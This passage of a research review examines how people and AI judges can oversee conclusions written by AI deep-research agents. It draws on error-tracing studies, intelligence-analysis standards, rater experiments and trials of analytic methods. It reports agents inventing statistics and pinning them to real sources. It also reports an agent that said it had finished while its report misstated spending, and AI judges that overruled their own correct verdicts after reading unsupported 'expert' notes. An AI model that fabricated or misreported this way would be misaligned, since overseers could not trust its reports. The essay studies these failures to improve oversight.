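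AI-Q's agents also ran on different models, GPT-5.2 for the orchestrator and the much smaller Nemotron Nano 30B for the researcher agents. Hallucinations made up 31% of the orchestrator's mistakes in the sample and 79% of the researcher agents'. TrajectoryKit used one small model, gpt-oss-20b, for every agent, and 95% of the errors in its final reports were hallucinations. Typically, its orchestrator made up a precise statistic and attached it to a real source. Hirsch and colleagues therefore suspect that the model matters more than the agent's place in the pipeline, but they did not test this by swapping models.

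Summaries of a single page were much more accurate than summaries that combined several. MS-Agent's searcher summarised one page at a time and made errors in 0.9% of sentences, while AI-Q's summarised up to three search results together and made errors in 62.0%. Models from different companies wrote these summaries, so combining pages may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that some synthesis errors occur in work that a developer would label as gathering.

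### How much blame the orchestrator deserves

The 84.7% figure depends on where the tracing stops. If a researcher agent invents a fact and the orchestrator repeats it without a citation, the judge attributes the error to the orchestrator without checking the researcher's note.

The percentages imply about 236 traced errors in AI-Q's reports. Tracing stopped at the orchestrator for 200 of them. About 60 of those were hallucinations, meaning that the notes did not fully support the sentence, so the orchestrator had added something, whatever the researcher agents had done. The other 140 or so were citation faults, and any of these might hide an earlier mistake.

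It is unknown how many of those 140 sentences contain an earlier mistake. If the notes behind them were as bad as the average note, about 99 of the sentences would contain one, and the orchestrator would be the first agent at fault in only 43% of the 236 cases. But researcher agents caused errors in only about 9% of the sentences that the orchestrator handled properly. At that rate, about 13 of the 140 would contain an earlier mistake, and the orchestrator would be the first agent at fault in 79% of the cases.

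A missing citation is usually less serious than an invented fact. Only about 73 of the 236 errors in AI-Q's final reports (31%) were hallucinations. The orchestrator made about four in five of these hallucinations, so it remains the largest known source of unsupported claims. Some of these claims may be true, because the test checks them only against the agent's notes. In one case, the orchestrator added points about Japanese shoppers that weren't in its notes, but the page it cited discussed some of them.

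The judge also makes mistakes. Its verdict matched the human annotators' final verdict on 76% of 50 AI-Q sentences. Some mismatches may have been between two kinds of citation fault, which wouldn't change which agent is blamed. But tracing an error to a searcher requires three correct verdicts in a row, and if each independently has a 76% chance of being right, all three will be right only 44% of the time.

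Other methods define blame differently. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns it to the earliest action whose correction would reverse the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns it to the point at which failure became inevitable, so a verifier that should have caught an earlier mistake and didn't is at fault. If a searcher invents a figure, a researcher agent copies it, a verifier approves the note, and the orchestrator repeats the figure without a citation, the first definition would blame the searcher and the second would blame the verifier.

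| Rule | Agent blamed |
|---|---|
| First mistake met going backwards (Hirsch and colleagues) | Orchestrator |
| Earliest action whose correction reverses the failure (Wang and colleagues) | Searcher |
| Point at which failure became inevitable (Chen and colleagues) | Verifier |

Each answer is useful for a different fix. The developer could improve the orchestrator's citations, the searcher's summaries or the verifier's checks, but only better summaries or checks would keep the false figure out of the report.

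Even with an agreed rule, finding the mistake is hard. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs on tasks such as web research and software repair, and had experts label the agent and step at fault. An AI investigator with the complete logs and the correct answer named the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Letting an investigator rerun parts of the task raised step accuracy to 33.3%. Without the agents' inputs in the log, accuracy fell to 56% for the agent and 19% for the step. An overseer therefore needs to record what each agent received as well as what it wrote. Without the correct answer, which an overseer of open-ended research won't have, accuracy was 59.1% for the agent and 26.1% for the step.

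### Two fixes for AI-Q

Hirsch and colleagues used their results to make two small changes to AI-Q and tested each separately on 50 tasks. The first changed what the orchestrator received, replacing the researcher agents' notes, which were the least reliable material in the system, with snippets from the pages the notes cited, which were the most reliable. The second added a sentence to the orchestrator's prompt forbidding it to use uncited information.

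| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Snippets in place of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| No uncited information | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentences they are attached to. The ± figures are standard errors, and for recall they are nearly as large as the gains of about five points. All three versions answered the same tasks, so comparing them task by task might give a clearer result, but the published averages alone don't rule out chance. The unmodified system's recall also differed by almost six points between the 20 tasks used for tracing and the 50 used here.

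Tracing errors again after the second fix showed that uncited output had fallen from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, which is strong evidence that the instruction worked as intended. But citation faults of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, so the orchestrator still made other citation mistakes, and hallucinations made up a larger share of its errors. The researcher agents' share of all final-report errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%.

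The score for report quality hardly changed. It covers comprehensiveness, depth, following instructions and readability, so it might not show whether the reports' conclusions had become more or less sound.

### Conclusions outside the test

The tracing method doesn't check most of what makes synthesis difficult. The judge first decides whether a sentence needs a citation, and its instructions exempt summaries, conclusions and inferences based on earlier parts of the text. In the earlier report that wrongly averaged trials A, B and C, the three trial results would pass, and the judge would probably skip the average.

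A report that left out trial C could also pass. The 84.7% figure therefore describes where unsupported and badly cited statements enter a report. It can't be used as the synthesis error rate in the earlier arithmetic, and it doesn't show how often whole conclusions are wrong, which the benchmarks with answer keys are meant to measure.

### Classifying errors across whole runs

Two taxonomies cover a wider range of faults. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) presents DEFT, which is based on about 1,000 reports. Five language models proposed categories, and three human experts tested and revised them until 14 remained.

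| DEFT stage | Share of failures | Largest category |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 28.14% | Lack of analytical depth (11.09%) |
| Retrieval | 33.10% | Too little outside information (16.30%) |
| Generation | 38.76% | Fabrication (18.95%) |

The generation stage includes reports that ignored the requested format or length (10.73%), so these figures don't necessarily show that writing causes the most trouble. The stages also describe where a fault appears, which may not be where it began. The OPPO team found that fabrication tended to accompany poor retrieval, perhaps because agents made up what they had failed to find. If so, better retrieval might reduce a fault that DEFT counts under generation. The categories closest to weighing evidence wrongly are failure to integrate information (2.91%) and deficient analytical rigour (4.31%). Their small shares may mean that such errors are rare or that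 coders seldom notice them.

In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated technical faults, such as malformed commands and blocked web pages, from faults in the research itself. They then had GPT-5 read the logs of two systems on the 100 DeepResearch Bench tasks and look for three research faults. A run could have more than one of these faults.

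| Fault | Open Deep Research | Step Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored contradictions or relied too much on one source | 10 | 23 |
| Wrote claims the evidence did not support | 25 | 80 |
| Drifted from the user's request | 51 | 7 |
| None of these | 44 | 13 |

The two systems failed in almost opposite ways, so fixing the most common fault in one would do little for the other. They also ran on different models, which makes it impossible to attribute the difference to their design. GPT-5 both powered and judged Open Deep Research, which may have raised its score.

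Ignoring contradictions is the closest of these three faults to wrong weighting. In one run, an agent reported conflicting figures for an airport's economic impact without reconciling them. DEFT has no single category for this, and its percentages are shares of all failures, whereas Yu and colleagues counted affected runs. Comparing the two studies' figures therefore can't show whether agents improved from one study to the next.

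### Early evidence and neglected evidence

An agent can also go wrong by interpreting evidence based on what it found first. In *IterSynth*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a search agent that keeps a running summary. One role reads the summary and either requests another search or gives the final answer. The other reads each set of search results and rewrites the summary. The original pages are then gone from the agent's context, so a mistake in the summary can affect everything that follows.

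When Wu and colleagues inspected failed runs by hand, they found that in some, a source that looked authoritative but was wrong entered the summary early. The agent then interpreted later, correct evidence to fit that source and tended to search for support for it. In other runs, the summary recorded two correct facts but dropped the relationship between them, and the final answer was wrong even though the agent had found everything it needed. They don't report how often either problem occurred.

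Wu and colleagues also replaced the trained model with an untrained one in each role. The average score on three benchmarks fell from 58.9 to 41.5 when the untrained model wrote the summaries, and to 17.8 when it did the planning. They conclude that planning is the more demanding job. But the model in the planning role also gives the final answer, so the larger drop reflects both worse searching and worse conclusions.

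*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested six deep research systems on 100 tasks chosen to provoke errors. The agents used far fewer passages from later searches than from early ones, even when the later results were more relevant. This fits what Wu and colleagues saw, though an agent may also need fewer new passages once it has an answer.

Zhan and colleagues also tried to measure omission. Their software sorts the retrieved passages into groups with similar content and ranks the groups by relevance to the question. For each group the agent ignored, the penalty is

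penalty = passages in the group × less relevant groups that the agent used / rank of the group

Suppose a group of six passages about the harms of drug X ranks second, and the agent ignores it but uses three less relevant groups. The penalty is 6 × 3 / 2 = 9. If the agent instead ignores a single passage about trial C that also ranks second, the penalty is only 1.5, even though trial C had 12,000 patients. The measure can therefore detect neglected evidence, but the penalty depends partly on how many passages repeat that evidence.

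The agents seemed to have a similar bias. Among the most relevant quarter of groups, they ignored 83.6% of the small ones and 74.4% of the large ones. So a small trial that many websites repeat may get more attention than a large trial described in a single paper.

For drug X, an agent might first find a press release about trial A and record that the drug more than halves strokes. When it later finds trial C, it might add that "a larger trial found a smaller effect, although a fifth of its patients stopped taking the drug". Even if both statements were accurate and correctly cited, the summary would still treat trial A, the weakest trial, as the main result.

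## Tests of the people and AI judges who review conclusions

A citation check would pass a report that cites all three trials of drug X correctly but presents trial A as the main result. An overseer could instead ask a human or AI reviewer whether the reasoning is sound. Researchers have tested such reviewers by comparing the scores that different people give the same report, and by planting errors to see which reviewers find them.

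### Nine standards for intelligence analysis

In 2004, after the intelligence failures over 9/11 and Iraq's weapons, the US Congress passed a law that required regular reviews of finished intelligence reports and created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI set out criteria for the reviews in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), lists nine "tradecraft standards" for analysts. Bishop's *Benchmarking Best Practices* (2024) gives the one-word names that agency staff use for them.

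| Standard | What a report should do | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods | Sources |
| Uncertainty | Explain how likely the judgments are and how confident the analysts are | Reasoning |
| Distinguishing | Separate information from assumptions and judgments | Reasoning |
| Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations | Reasoning |
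| Relevance | Address the reader's needs and the implications | Usefulness |
| Logic | Support judgments with evidence and coherent argument | Reasoning |
| Consistency | Explain changes from earlier judgments | Reasoning |
| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgments the information allows | Reasoning |
| Visual | Use charts, maps or other images where they help | Presentation |

The sorting in the last column is rough, since an analyst's confidence also depends on the sources. Still, six of the nine standards mainly concern reasoning, while only 8 of the 82 items in the three systematic-review checklists cover interpretation.

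Several of the standards address faults in the Iraq estimate. ODNI encourages analysts to say which sources matter most to their key judgments, which would have shown how much depended on Curveball. Analysts must also state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what would follow if it were wrong. When they use "likely" or "probable", it must mean a chance of 55% to 80%.

Accuracy is the hardest standard to grade, because reviewers seldom know the truth when they read a report. ODNI's rubric avoids this problem by having them assess how plainly the analysts stated a judgment. Reviewers grade most standards from "poor" to "excellent", but for accuracy they label the judgments "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned". The false claim that Iraq had biological weapons was stated flatly, so it could have earned the top label.

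Bishop writes that evaluators at ODNI and the agencies have seen steady improvement. This is weak evidence of better reasoning, because the evaluators used the same rubric that analysts were learning to satisfy. According to Bishop, supporters and many critics agree that the standards have raised the minimum quality of reports, though not necessarily that of the best ones.

### Agreement among raters

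Marcoci (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, identified three assumptions behind the directive: that reviewers can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture the main elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments.

Researchers tested the assumption about consistency in an experiment published in 2019. Fifteen people with experience marking essays scored 64 reports using a slightly shortened version of ODNI's rubric. They first trained for two hours, scoring sample reports and settling disagreements about what the criteria meant.

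The reports answered four invented intelligence problems, each of which came with all the information needed to solve it. Because the writers had to reason about the evidence but not gather it, the experiment is an unusually clean test of whether people can rate a synthesis.

The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation. It is close to 1 if nearly all the variation in scores comes from differences between the reports, and close to 0 if nearly all of it comes from the raters.

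| Raters whose scores are averaged | Reliability | Usual description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.50 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.61 | Good |
| 6 | 0.77 | Excellent |
| 15 | 0.90 | Excellent |

The 95% confidence interval is 0.27 to 0.50 for a single rater and 0.42 to 0.80 for three raters. The researchers advised using at least three raters because real intelligence problems are harder than the ones in the experiment.

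Averaging helps because one rater's harshness can offset another's leniency. If a single rater has reliability r, a standard formula predicts the reliability of an average over k raters:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.366 and k = 3, this gives 0.63, close to the measured 0.61. But averaging removes only the errors that differ between raters. If every rater is impressed by confident prose, the average of 15 scores will be very consistent and still favour confident prose.

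The raters' comments suggest that the rubric led them to share some errors of this kind. One felt that the rubric rewarded writers for adding headings and separating information, even when they did so badly. Another described a report that scored very well for its clear message even though it didn't answer the question. A third pointed out that a writer who gave a probability without explaining it could score higher than one who explained it wrongly.

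Better criteria can improve reliability as much as adding raters. Dropping the item on charts and images raised the reliability of three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, about as much as doubling the number of raters would.

The experiment didn't test whether highly rated reports were more accurate. In a separate comparison, rubric scores broadly matched the research team's assessments of quality, but those assessments were also opinions. The raters were new to the rubric, and experienced reviewers might agree more. But they would be rating real reports, whose problems don't come with all the evidence supplied, and that might lower agreement.

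Medical reviewers make a similar judgment when they use GRADE to rate their certainty in the evidence. They normally start evidence from randomised trials at "high" and lower the rating for problems such as bias, conflicting results or a wide confidence interval. For drug X, one reviewer might lower the rating once because the interval includes both benefit and harm. Another might lower it again because a fifth of the patients in trial C stopped taking the drug.

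In 2013, Reem Mustafa and colleagues had 25 people rate the evidence on 16 medical outcomes. Agreement between individual raters was about 0.3 when they relied on a general impression and about 0.7 when they followed GRADE. Agreement did not improve when pairs of raters discussed the evidence and submitted a joint rating. That last finding matters for ODNI because its procedure has two reviewers agree on a rating and a third check it, rather than averaging three independent scores.

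GRADE divides one judgment into narrower ones, which probably explains much of the gain. But it rates only how certain the evidence is, and reviewers who agree on that can still disagree about the conclusion. When Jefferson and Soares-Weiser argued about what the mask review showed, they did not dispute its certainty ratings.

### People who check AI output

ODNI's reviewers and the raters in these experiments were told to evaluate what they read, but someone who uses an AI system to write a report may not check its reasoning at all.

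*Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) tested CoSLR, a prototype that uses AI agents to help write systematic reviews. The user must approve the search plan, the choice of papers and the final report before the process can continue. Each approval takes a single confirmation, whether or not the user has read anything.

Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, used the system for about 15 minutes. They then rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking".

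| Trust in unchecked output | Participants |
|---|---|
| Low (1 or 2 out of 5) | 19 (30%) |
| Neutral (3) | 22 (35%) |
| High (4 or 5) | 22 (35%) |

People who expected CoSLR to save them more time tended to trust it more, although the correlation was modest (0.30). About 70% of participants wanted more opportunities to intervene by hand.

Some respondents may have taken "additional" to mean checks beyond the three approvals that the system already required, so these answers don't show that a third of users would skip the checks. Islam and colleagues also didn't measure the quality of CoSLR's reports, so it is impossible to say whether high trust was a mistake. Still, the result shows that an overseer can't treat a recorded approval as evidence that somebody evaluated the synthesis.

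Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed how people check an AI agent's work. They asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made an automatic test fail, and in two it had a defect that the test missed. The researchers had told everyone that the test covered only basic functions.

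In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, but it had a hidden defect that made it ignore refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this. But a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a balance above zero and know that something was wrong.

Two participants' data were incomplete. One of those participants was working on a task with a hidden defect, which left 71 tasks with hidden defects to analyse. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded how far each participant got.

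| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, for a total of 28 out of 71, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they never produced any evidence that could have exposed the defect, though they had often tried something else, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In the other nine, they had the evidence but either misread it or failed to repair the code.

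In 79% of the failures, participants still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes when they had and 5.8 minutes when they hadn't.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. In the next three, participants were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks were better targeted, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of that improvement. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure is based on only six people, so it could easily change in a larger study.

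These were short programming exercises, and the results can't be transferred directly to research reports. A programmer can make up a case with a known answer, such as a charge and an equal refund, and run it. Someone reading a synthesis can occasionally do something similar, such as adding up the strokes in the report that averaged three trials of drug X and found a third fewer, and getting a reduction of 7%. But no quick calculation shows whether an analyst has given too much weight to a defector's story. Errors of synthesis may therefore be even harder to detect, and checking citations may give people the same unjustified confidence as rerunning the supplied example.

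### AI judges that receive a hint

A developer who can't afford human reviewers may use an AI judge. Some of these judges can run code, search files and query databases, so they don't have to rely on the agent's account of its own work.

A judge with access to evidence may not rely on it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four such judges a misleading note and measured how often they changed a correct verdict. The judges were two Claude models, one Qwen model and one open-weight OpenAI model, tested on five sets of tasks that included database work, software repair and checking claims on the web. Automatic tests or existing labels supplied the right answers.

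Each judge first assessed a piece of work three times without a note, and the majority verdict was taken as its verdict. It then assessed the same work three more times with a note that contradicted that verdict. The note claimed, without giving evidence, that an expert had reviewed the work and was confident that it met, or failed to meet, the requirements.

In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. A judge opened the database, confirmed that all 200 rows were there and passed the work. When given the expert's note, the judge confirmed the same 200 rows but deferred to the expert and failed the work.

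Every judge gave up some correct verdicts on every set of tasks, and the worst combination of judge and tasks lost about 40%. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one correct verdict in ten. Telling the judge in a note that there was a problem had much more influence than asking it to look for one. Confident wording and a claim of expertise also increased the effect.

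Brown and colleagues had three AI models compare the judges' runs with and without the note to find out what went wrong. In 67% of the harmful changes by one Claude model and 75% of those by the other, the judge had investigated as before and reached the right conclusion, then overruled it. The two smaller models were more likely to stop searching early or invent a reason to agree. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because one of the three models that classified the changes was also one of the judges under study.

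The Claude judges changed their verdicts slightly more often in runs where they had taken more investigative steps. This doesn't prove that investigating made them easier to influence, since difficult cases probably take more steps and leave more room for doubt.

The notes also did some good, because each one contradicted the judge and so was right whenever the judge had been wrong. Brown and colleagues tested four safeguards on one of the Claude models and counted both effects.

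| Safeguard | Correct verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| An instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Advice drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| A requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| A second check of "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

Whether a safeguard helps therefore depends on how good the judge is, and one that helps a strong judge could make a weak one worse. If a judge were right about 80 of 100 reports before seeing any notes, contradictory notes would reduce that to about 72, and the instruction not to defer would bring it back to 78. If the judge were right about only 50, the notes would raise that to 56, and the instruction would lower it to about 54.

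Requiring the judge to cite evidence had little effect, which fits the finding that it usually had the right evidence already. An overseer can avoid part of the problem by hiding earlier verdicts from the judge. But a judge reviewing a synthesis always sees at least one verdict, the report's own conclusion. A confident conclusion could plausibly influence a judge as a confident note does, but Brown and colleagues did not test this.

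### AI judges that check one criterion at a time

AI judges do much better when someone has divided the question into specific criteria. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) describe Sauron, a judge they built at Scale AI. It assesses an agent's work against a list of requirements, using both the final result and the log of the agent's actions.

One AI model investigates and proposes factual claims, each with a pointer to its source. A script checks exact values. A separate model checks claims that need interpretation, seeing only the claim and the cited passage so that the investigator's reasoning can't sway it. A final step accepts the investigator's verdict only if the verified claims support it.

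In one example, a user asked an agent to track February's spending and update a savings report, and the agent replied that it had finished. Sauron found that the saved report listed $1,147 in Amazon purchases, while the account data the agent had retrieved listed $1,832.48. An overseer could similarly compare a synthesizer's report with the evidence it received to find any evidence it had misreported.

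Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 tasks done by an AI personal assistant. People had labelled 2,586 criteria for these tasks as met or unmet. Sauron's F1 score for finding unmet criteria was 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the next best method. It disagreed with the human labels on 65 criteria, or 2.5%.

The researchers also planted 637 faults in other tasks and paired each faulty version with a clean one. Some of the rival judges normally can't see the agent's log, so the researchers gave it to two of them for a fairer comparison.

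| Judge | Faulty versions flagged | Clean versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric, with the full log | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf, with the full log | 74% | 7% |

The two rivals did especially badly when the agent's account contradicted the final result. On those pairs, both flagged the clean version more often than the faulty one, even though they had the log. A judge needs logs to find some omissions and contradictions, but also needs a method for comparing the logs with the report.

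Sauron disagreed with the human labellers in only 65 cases. Sanayei and colleagues read them all and found that Sauron had usually interpreted a criterion more strictly. Only three of the disputes were about the evidence. In the other 62, the judge and the humans disagreed about what the criterion required, which more evidence would not have settled.

The company tested its own product on its own tasks, all done by one agent, so the product's lead may be smaller elsewhere. A bigger limitation for research reports is that somebody had to write the criteria. Criteria such as "the report gives a confidence interval for the combined result" or "the report weights the trials by their size" would suit a judge like Sauron, and either could expose an error in a report on drug X. But a criterion such as "the report gives trial C the right weight" would leave the judge with the original problem. The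 overseer therefore has to anticipate what might go wrong, which the programmers who missed hidden defects had trouble doing.

### AI judges of research proposals

Some judgments are hard to divide into criteria. Deciding which of two research proposals is better requires weighing how important, original and practical each one is, and there may be no result to check for years. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could make this choice for AI safety proposals.

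Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements, and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only the 92 pairs for which they reported "strong" confidence in the label. Baig and colleagues estimated that a human researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

With 92 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5's score runs from about 50% to 70%, so the model may have been a modestly useful judge or hardly better than chance.

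The researchers would probably agree less than 77% of the time on ordinary proposals, because the benchmark left out pairs they were unsure about. The labels record which proposals researchers preferred after discussion, and nobody yet knows which would have led to better research. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that the test gave its judges enough resources to form a considered opinion. A model with more time and the ability to search might do better.

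*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) reports a similar weakness on a different set of proposals. Human panels and AI judges scored proposals that answered the same research questions. The best AI judge, a Claude Sonnet model, gave scores that had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the human scores and were 0.83 points lower on average. The AI judges could roughly reproduce the usual pattern of human scores, but they didn't consistently separate stronger proposals from weaker ones.

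Judging a proposal and judging a conclusion both require weighing several considerations without an answer key, though a conclusion might be easier for an AI judge to assess if it can read the report's evidence. An overseer who wants to use an AI judge on conclusions should first measure how well it agrees with experts on similar reports, because a high score on narrow criteria such as Sauron's is weak evidence of that agreement.

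### AI drafting and review at the CIA

The CIA plans to use AI to write conclusions and to review them. In April 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments, edit their text, and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* quotes him as saying that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". He also said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and that within a decade its officers would manage teams of AI agents.

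Drafting key judgments is hard to separate from thinking. Whoever writes the draft chooses which claims to put first, which caveats to keep and whether to write "probably" or "has". An analyst can change any of these choices, but only after noticing them. Ellis said that AI would flag trends for human analysts to review. Defense One does not describe how people would approve a key judgment that AI had drafted.

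Checking drafts against the standards seems a more promising use of AI. It could reliably notice that a draft combines a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence, which ODNI forbids, or that it never mentions an alternative explanation. Judging whether the draft takes the alternative seriously is much harder, and human raters disagreed about such things even after training. Three runs of one model would not be equivalent to three independent raters, because copies of a model tend to share habits, as Gao and Xiao found.

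If the same model writes and reviews a draft, it may favour its own work, and a draft written to satisfy the rubric could pass even if its reasoning was poor.

In June 2026, a researcher at the National Intelligence University argued in the CIA's journal that current tradecraft gives agencies no way to validate machine-generated judgments. Analysts short of time may accept AI-written text uncritically, and reviewers then have to judge reasoning that is only partly the analyst's. The article recommends recording which parts AI contributed and which prompts produced them, keeping audit logs, and using several models so that analysts don't all converge on one answer. It offers no data on whether these measures work, but the records and logs would at least give reviewers more to examine than a finished draft.

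## Tests of procedures that constrain or repeat the synthesis

Reviewers who see only a finished conclusion often disagree about it or miss its faults. An overseer can instead control how the synthesizer works, or have other analysts repeat the synthesis and compare the results.

### Registered protocols

Teams that write systematic reviews can publish their protocol in the Cochrane Library before they collect the studies, or register it in PROSPERO, a public register that opened in 2011. For example, if the protocol for a drug review names all strokes as the main outcome but the finished review leads with fatal strokes, a reader can see the change and ask for the reason.

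In 2010, Jamie Kirkham and colleagues compared 288 Cochrane reviews with their protocols. The outcomes differed in 64 of them (22%), and 48 of those had changed a primary outcome. Reviewers could remember why in 28 cases. In eight of these, they had made the change after seeing results from individual trials, and none of the eight reviews mentioned it. Outcomes that reviewers had promoted were about two thirds more likely to be statistically significant. In 2016, Andrea Tricco and colleagues found that about a third of the PROSPERO reviews they examined had changed their primary outcome or never specified one.

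A change can be legitimate, for example when a team discovers that no trial measured the outcome it planned to use. But nobody could have found the eight suspicious changes without the protocols.

A biased team can also follow its protocol exactly. Reviews cover trials that are already published, so the team may know the main results before it writes the rules. Someone who has read trials A and B could write a rule that excludes trials in which many patients stopped treatment, which would remove trial C. An AI model may also remember the trials from its training. The overseer can reduce this risk by having someone else write the rules, ideally someone who doesn't know the field's results.

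Protocols also tend to specify methods in more detail than conclusions. A team could add a rule that it will say the drug reduces strokes only if the whole confidence interval shows a reduction. For drug X, where the interval includes both benefit and harm, this would prevent an overstated conclusion, but it would not settle how to account for the patients who stopped taking the drug. The author of a rule can also make it too lenient. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for support, it still supported the hypothesis in most of the runs where it had written a rule in advance.

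### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, wanted to stop analysts from accepting the first explanation that seemed good enough. In a 1999 book chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he set out a procedure now known as ACH. The analyst lists every reasonable hypothesis and all the important evidence, including assumptions and things that ought to have happened but didn't. The analyst then uses a matrix to check whether each item of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis.

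Here is a small matrix for Iraq's aluminium tubes:

| Evidence | Tubes are for centrifuges | Tubes are for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| The alloy is strong enough for either use | Consistent | Consistent |
| Iraq says the tubes are for rockets | Consistent (a cover story) | Consistent |
| Alloy and dimensions match Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Iraq wants enough for at least 100,000 centrifuges | Inconsistent | Consistent |
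| The specifications are unusually tight | Consistent | Inconsistent |

The first two rows fit both hypotheses, so they can't help the analyst choose and should come out of the matrix. The analyst then counts the inconsistencies in each column. The centrifuge hypothesis has two and the rocket hypothesis has one, so rockets are tentatively the better explanation. Heuer ignored the consistent items at this stage because it is easy to compile a long list of evidence that fits almost any reasonable hypothesis. He called the count a rough ranking and wrote that the analyst must still make the decision.

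A synthesizer who favours centrifuges can still conclude that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Army's main rocket analysts didn't know the dimensions of the Nasser 81, and without that row, each hypothesis has one piece of evidence against it. If the synthesizer also decides that Iraq might be stockpiling spare tubes, the large order becomes consistent with centrifuges, and the matrix then favours them. An overseer can at least see from the matrix which cell to question.

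### Controlled trials of ACH

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half, chosen at random, learned the method in a half-day session. All 50 then judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, and how common each fact was in every tribe. The most likely answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

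| Result | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Tested how the conclusion depended on key evidence or assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Gave a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

ACH gives no guidance on how likely each hypothesis was to begin with. This mattered here because the 12 facts alone slightly favour the Acanda tribe, at 36% to 33% for the Conda. But the Acanda make up only 5% of the population and the Conda 30%, and taking this into account lowers the probability for the Acanda to 8%.

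The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm to accuracy. It gives clearer evidence about how people use the method. Only five of the 25 trained analysts based their choice solely on inconsistent evidence, as they had been taught. Heuer had promised an "audit trail", and told analysts who disagreed with their matrix to add whatever was missing from it, but nine of the 25 gave a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. An overseer who read those nine matrices would have learned little about why the analysts reached their conclusions.

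The untrained analysts may also have had less bias to correct than Heuer expected. Of the 20 whose method Dhami and colleagues could classify, 16 had weighed evidence on both sides and four had counted only the supporting evidence.

A defender of ACH could object that the task was too simple. It supplied all the hypotheses, although Heuer thought people were especially poor at generating them, and it involved no deception. Martha Whitesmith's 2019 trial used a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias among her participants nor the effect of the order in which they received the evidence.

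In their own trial, Karvetski and Mandel asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, using vague background checks and informants of varying reliability. The cases had no known answers, so they measured whether each person's judgments were consistent, for example whether the probabilities of the two possibilities added up to 100%. The ACH group did no better than the others and gave weight to evidence that favoured neither side.

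*Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) found no sign of the expected bias, either in participants who used ACH or in those who didn't. Both groups paid more attention to evidence that might clear the suspect. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether ACH can reduce the bias, and participants also seemed not to apply the method properly.

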